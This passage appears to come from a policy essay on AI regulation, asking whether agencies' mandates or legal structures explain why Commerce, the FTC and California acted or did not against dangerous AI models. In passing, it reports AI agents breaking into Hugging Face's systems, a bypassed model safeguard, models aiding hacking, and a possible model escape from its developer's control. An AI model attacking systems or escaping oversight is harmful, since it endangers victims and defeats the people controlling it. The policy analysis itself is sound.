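Under both methods, enforcers have to learn of a problem before they can act. Hugging Face noticed that agents had broken into its systems, and researchers at Amazon found the weakness in Fable's safeguards. Without these discoveries, California and Commerce might not have known there was anything to act on. The methods differ in what kind of information enforcers can use. Amazon had shown what a model could do, which was enough for an export-control letter but probably not for an FTC unfairness case.

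### Is structure just part of the mandate?

One objection is that mandate and structure can't be separated, because the statute that gives an agency a job usually also sets what it must prove and what it can order. On this view, Commerce did have a mandate. Congress had told it to keep sensitive technology from foreign adversaries, and a model that helps foreign spies break into computers arguably counts as sensitive technology.

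Commerce arguably had a relevant mandate, and the subjects it covered affected which dangers Commerce could address. Its letter applied to foreign nationals and relied on a rule about foreign military intelligence. Commerce would have found the letter much harder to justify if the worry had been that American users would misuse Fable, or that the model might escape from Anthropic's control.

The distinction is still useful because legislators can change one part of a statute without the other. If Congress added catastrophic AI risk to the FTC's list of subjects but left the unfairness test alone, the FTC would gain little, since its mandate is already so broad. If Congress instead let the agency treat a practice as unfair when the possible injury is enormous but improbable, as the FTC argued in LabMD, the agency could act against some catastrophic risks without a new subject on its list.

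SB 53 is the closest real example of a law that adds the subject to the mandate without fully changing what triggers action, and its definition of a reportable incident didn't clearly cover the attack on Hugging Face. Mandate and structure are therefore better understood as two parts of a law, either of which can prevent action, than as independent causes.

### How much can five cases show?

The explanations involve at least five factors: whether an authority has a mandate, preventive powers, willing leaders, enough expertise and visible evidence of danger. Even if each factor is either present or absent, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and five cases can cover at most five of them, so several different explanations could fit the same record.

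The cases also influenced one another. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after Commerce had forced Anthropic to withdraw its models, so its decision is weak evidence of what developers do voluntarily. And the record over-represents authorities that acted. If an agency could have used a preventive power against an AI model but never considered it, that would count against the structural explanation, but the case would probably go unnoticed.

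The most serious problem is that Commerce's preventive restrictions on Anthropic's models came only two months after Mythos Preview showed how good AI was becoming at hacking. It is therefore hard to separate the effect of the department's legal powers from the effect of officials' increased worry.

A fairer test compares authorities that faced the same evidence at the same time. From April 2026, regulators everywhere could read about Mythos Preview's hacking abilities. The White House wrote a review process, Commerce restricted the next models, and the Commission negotiated for access. Neither the FTC nor California's attorney general is known to have taken enforcement action over those abilities before the attack in July. This pattern supports the structural explanation only moderately, because federal security officials may have seen test results that other authorities had not.
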